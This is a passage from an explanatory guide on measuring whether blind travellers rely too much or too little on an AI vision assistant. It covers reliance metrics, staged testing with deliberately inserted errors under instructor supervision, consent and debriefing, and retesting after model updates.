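The hedge reduces total harm by more than a third, but a maker who counted only right decisions would have rejected it, because it reduces those too. It prevents six dangerous mistakes and adds 12 cautious ones, so it is worthwhile whenever following wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting good advice.

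The hedge also helped participants tell correct messages from wrong ones, as well as making them more wary. If they had rejected at random half of the messages they would otherwise have followed, they would have followed six wrong messages and only 36 correct ones, compared with 60 correct ones in the example. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes more formally between losses from following advice too often or too seldom overall and losses from failing to tell good advice from bad.

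But a user who rejected every message would follow no incorrect messages and reject 80 correct ones, for a total penalty of 80. With these penalties, hedged wording is no better than ignoring the assistant, and plain wording is worse. A test should always include this comparison and also have participants make the same decisions with the assistant switched off.

The result also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Researchers usually insert more errors than users would normally meet, because otherwise they would wait hours for each one. Suppose the real error rate is 2%, and users follow and reject messages at the same rates as in the test. In 1,000 messages, plain wording leads them to follow 12 wrong messages and reject 98 correct ones. Hedged wording leads them to follow six wrong messages and reject 245 correct ones. If following a wrong message counts as ten times as harmful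 as rejecting a correct one, total harm is 218 with plain wording and 305 with hedged wording, so the hedge now does more harm than good. With this weighting, the two wordings break even at an error rate of about 4.8%.

A maker should therefore recalculate the expected harm using the error rate from its own measurements. The result will still be approximate, because people who meet fewer errors will probably trust the assistant more and follow a larger share of the errors that remain. The calculation also assumes that the assistant hedges every answer. Hedging only the doubtful ones would cause fewer needless rejections.

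Twenty wrong messages are too few to estimate precisely how often people follow them. If people follow 12 of 20, the true share could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, and if they follow six, from 15% to 52%. These ranges overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because messages heard by the same person aren't fully independent.

In studies of other kinds of AI advice, changes that reduce either overreliance or underreliance often leave the other the same or make it worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some methods, such as making people think before they see the advice, reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The combined score for appropriate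 reliance rose even though people were no better at catching errors. A maker should therefore publish both rates along with any combined score.

### Asking for a decision before the message

Counts of followed messages don't show whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. A traveller who has already heard the parallel traffic surge would have decided correctly without hearing "walk". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide once on their own, hear the advice, and then decide again. They calculate two rates:

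relative AI reliance = (starts wrong, hears correct advice, ends right) / (starts wrong, hears correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (starts right, hears wrong advice, ends right) / (starts right, hears wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low first rate means underreliance and a low second rate means overreliance.

These rates can change how we judge the plain wording. Suppose participants had started out wrong before 32 of the 80 correct messages and changed their minds after 24 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 75%. In the other 48 cases the assistant only confirmed what they already thought, so the 90% of correct messages that they followed partly reflects their own skill. Suppose they had also started out right before 16 of the 20 wrong messages and kept their decision after eight of them. Their relative self-reliance is 8/16, or 50%. The assistant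 led them to abandon a right decision eight times. They also followed the other four wrong messages, but they had already been wrong before hearing those.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI model was wrong about half of them. One group also saw which words had influenced the model. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. Average trust ratings were almost the same in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

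The formulas leave out cases where the person and the assistant agree from the start, which is a serious omission for travel. A user who already thinks the floor is clear may hear "clear floor" and walk into a staircase. The assistant didn't change her mind, but without its message she might have made one more sweep with her cane. Raees and Papangelis compare this approach with two others that count such cases, one as overreliance and the other as "detrimental reliance". A maker could report these cases separately as confirmed errors.

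Asking for a first decision may also make people more careful than usual. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure at least in part, but a walker who hears an unexpected warning hasn't just stated a decision. A maker could ask for a first decision in some trials and give only the message in others. If participants follow more wrong messages when they aren't asked for a first decision, the trials that ask for one are underestimating overreliance. Participants should also be able to answer "I don't know, I'd wait", for example at a silent crossing.

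### Testing reliance without exposing anyone to traffic

Researchers should not let a blind person step into the road after falsely telling her that a signal shows "walk", but they can ask her to indicate when she would cross. In roundabout experiments that David Guth, Daniel Ashmead and colleagues published in 2005, six blind and six sighted people stood by the road and indicated when they judged a gap in traffic long enough to cross. The researchers compared each judgement with the time until the next vehicle arrived. The blind participants made more mistakes than the sighted ones and took longer to detect usable gaps, mainly at the busier roundabouts.

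In a related experiment by the same group, blind pedestrians actually crossed at a two-lane roundabout, and about 6% of their attempts were dangerous enough for someone to intervene, even without a faulty assistant misleading them. This is a good reason never to deliberately insert errors into an assistant's answers during real crossings.

A maker could adapt this work to a vision assistant in four stages. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

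| Stage | What the participant does | Inserted errors | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded or simulated traffic | Presses a button when she would start to cross | Wrong signal readings and missing warnings | She is indoors, away from vehicles |
| Real kerb | Says "I'd go now" and stays where she is | Wrong signal readings | She stands back from the edge, with an O&M instructor within reach |
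| Obstacle course | Walks with her cane | The assistant stays silent about soft obstacles | The instructor walks beside her, and the course has no drops |
| Ordinary route | Walks as she normally would | None | The instructor follows closely and stops her if needed |

The first stage lets researchers repeat the same scene for every participant and test errors that would be too dangerous elsewhere. Its weakness is that headphones or loudspeakers may not reproduce the faint noise of a distant car, and participants who can't hear the traffic properly will appear to rely too much on the assistant. Researchers can check for this by having the same people judge some crossings without the assistant, both indoors and at the kerb.

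Participants at a real kerb hear, smell and feel the street, but they only say "I'd go now" and don't actually cross. Some people will speak sooner than they would step, because a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Others may hesitate more with an instructor beside them. Troisi and Sauerburger's lessons already have students stand at a kerb and report what they hear, so many instructors know how to run this kind of exercise.

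The instructor needs the authority to end a trial at any moment, without asking the researcher. She shouldn't know which messages are wrong, because a sharp breath or a step forward could tip off the participant. The researcher who triggers the messages can stand farther away. This arrangement is safe only because participants never step out, no matter which message they hear.

Researchers should tell participants before they agree to take part that some messages will be deliberately wrong, but not which ones. This makes the test less realistic, because people who expect errors will look for them. But concealing the errors would mislead blind people about hazards they can't see, and they might reasonably distrust the next study. The warning probably lowers the measured overreliance without removing it, since people in the caption study also knew in advance that some captions would be wrong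 and still believed many of them.

After the session, the researchers should go through every inserted error with the participant. Otherwise she may go home with a false belief about a real place, for example about whether a crossing has a signal or a passage has stairs. They should also tell her how often the real assistant makes each kind of mistake, since a session full of inserted errors could put her off a tool that would help her.

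### Signs of overreliance in ordinary travel

The last stage contains no inserted errors, so researchers have to look for changes in how people travel. They can record the same person on similar routes with and without the assistant, and compare cane use, pauses and listening. A motion sensor on the cane can record the width of each sweep and the number of sweeps per step. Video can show how long the person pauses at a kerb or the top of a staircase. Listening is harder to observe, but researchers can note whether the person stops talking to the assistant before crossing and whether they wait for the sound of a passing car to fade.

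None of these signs proves overreliance. A shorter pause may mean that the assistant described the junction well and the user needed less time to understand it. Speed isn't evidence of skill either. In Hong and Kacorri's study, participants decided 2.5 seconds faster on their second attempt but were no better at finding errors. A shorter pause or a narrower sweep is worrying when it comes with more contacts, late stops or interventions by the instructor.

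Researchers can safely test whether a suspicious change in habit is harmful by using an obstacle that the assistant doesn't report, as in the trial suggested for the wrist pulse. If a participant has begun to sweep her cane less widely, they can place a foam block where she would have found it with her old sweep. If she walks into the block more often than she did before using the assistant, her new habit has made her less safe. If she still finds it, the narrower sweep may be harmless, at least for obstacles of that size.

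The comparison should also cover places where the person doesn't use the assistant. Someone whose cane technique has weakened over six months may be in more danger on the day her battery runs out than on any day the assistant is working.

### Small groups and slow changes

Studies with blind participants are usually small. Hong and Kacorri had 12 people, *StreetNav* had eight, and Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had 11 after two of their 13 recruits withdrew. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no relevant knowledge of. For measuring how much blind users rely on an assistant, a small study of blind travellers is more useful than a large study of sighted people judging hotel reviews, even though its results are less precise.

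Researchers can learn more from a small group by giving each person many trials and having everyone try both versions, half of them in the opposite order. They should report each participant's results as well as the average. In Hong and Kacorri's study, participants found 49% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some caught most errors and others caught very few. An assistant that suits the average user could be unsafe for those who catch very few.

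Recruitment makes this worse, because researchers often find participants through their own mailing lists and organisations of blind people. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues did this, and most of their participants had already used Be My Eyes. People who have recently lost their sight, haven't had O&M training or also have poor hearing may have fewer ways to check an answer. Makers should deliberately recruit these people and start them on the indoor stages. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too, so experienced users may still rely on the assistant too much.

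Reliance also changes with use. Lee and See describe a loop in which people have to use a system to learn what it can do, and then monitor it less as they come to trust it. A failure lowers trust most at first, but a smaller effect lingers. Small differences in initial trust can grow, because willing users gain experience while sceptical ones stop using the assistant and learn nothing more about it. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies track how reliance develops. Participants in the Be My AI study used the app at home for ten days, which is long by the field's standards but probably too short to change how they use a cane.

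A maker could run the reliance test on the first day and again after one month and six months. The most informative result is how a person responds to the first serious error after weeks of correct answers, and each participant can provide it only once. If none of 12 participants followed the error, the share of all users who would follow it could still be as high as 22%. This part of the test therefore needs many more people than the rest, although each of them needs only one short session at the end.

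### Repeating the test after each update

A new model makes different mistakes, but users formed their habits with the old one. Their trust adjusts slowly, so for a while they will rely on the assistant too much for tasks it now does worse and too little for tasks it now does better. Changing the voice, wording or threshold can also affect reliance, even if the model stays the same.

A more accurate model can increase overreliance and still be safer. Suppose 20 of every 100 messages are wrong and users follow 12 of them. An update cuts the wrong messages to 10, but users now trust the assistant more and follow nine. The share of errors they follow has risen from 60% to 90%, while the number has fallen from 12 to nine. A maker should report both the share and the number for each hazard. If the earlier 12 errors concerned doors and the nine now concern stairs, the update has made users less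 safe despite the lower total.

Repeating all four stages after every minor release would take too long. The maker can first run the old and new versions on a fixed set of recorded scenes to find which messages have changed. If only the descriptions of shop fronts have changed, a small indoor test may be enough. If messages about stairs, platform edges or signals have changed, the maker should repeat the kerb and obstacle stages before release, with some returning participants and some new ones. Comparing the two groups shows how habits from the old version affect the way people respond to the new one.

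The maker also has to know which version produced each answer. Be My AI moved from version 6.0 to 6.3 while Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues were collecting data, although those releases brought only minor fixes and language support. If the model is closed, the maker could detect many unannounced changes by running the same recorded scenes every day, and then decide whether to test users again.

After release, complaints are a poor measure of overreliance because they come from people who noticed the error. The maker could instead ask some users for permission to review a random sample of their pictures and the assistant's answers. Sighted reviewers would mark the wrong answers, and the maker would ask the users who received them what they did next. It should ask within a day or so, while they can still remember, and ask the same question of some users who got correct answers, so that being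 asked doesn't reveal that something was wrong.

The maker should never insert errors into the released product, where no instructor is present. Before each release, it should consult blind travellers and then set a limit, for each hazard, on the number of errors that users act on per 1,000 messages. It should withdraw any update that exceeds a limit.
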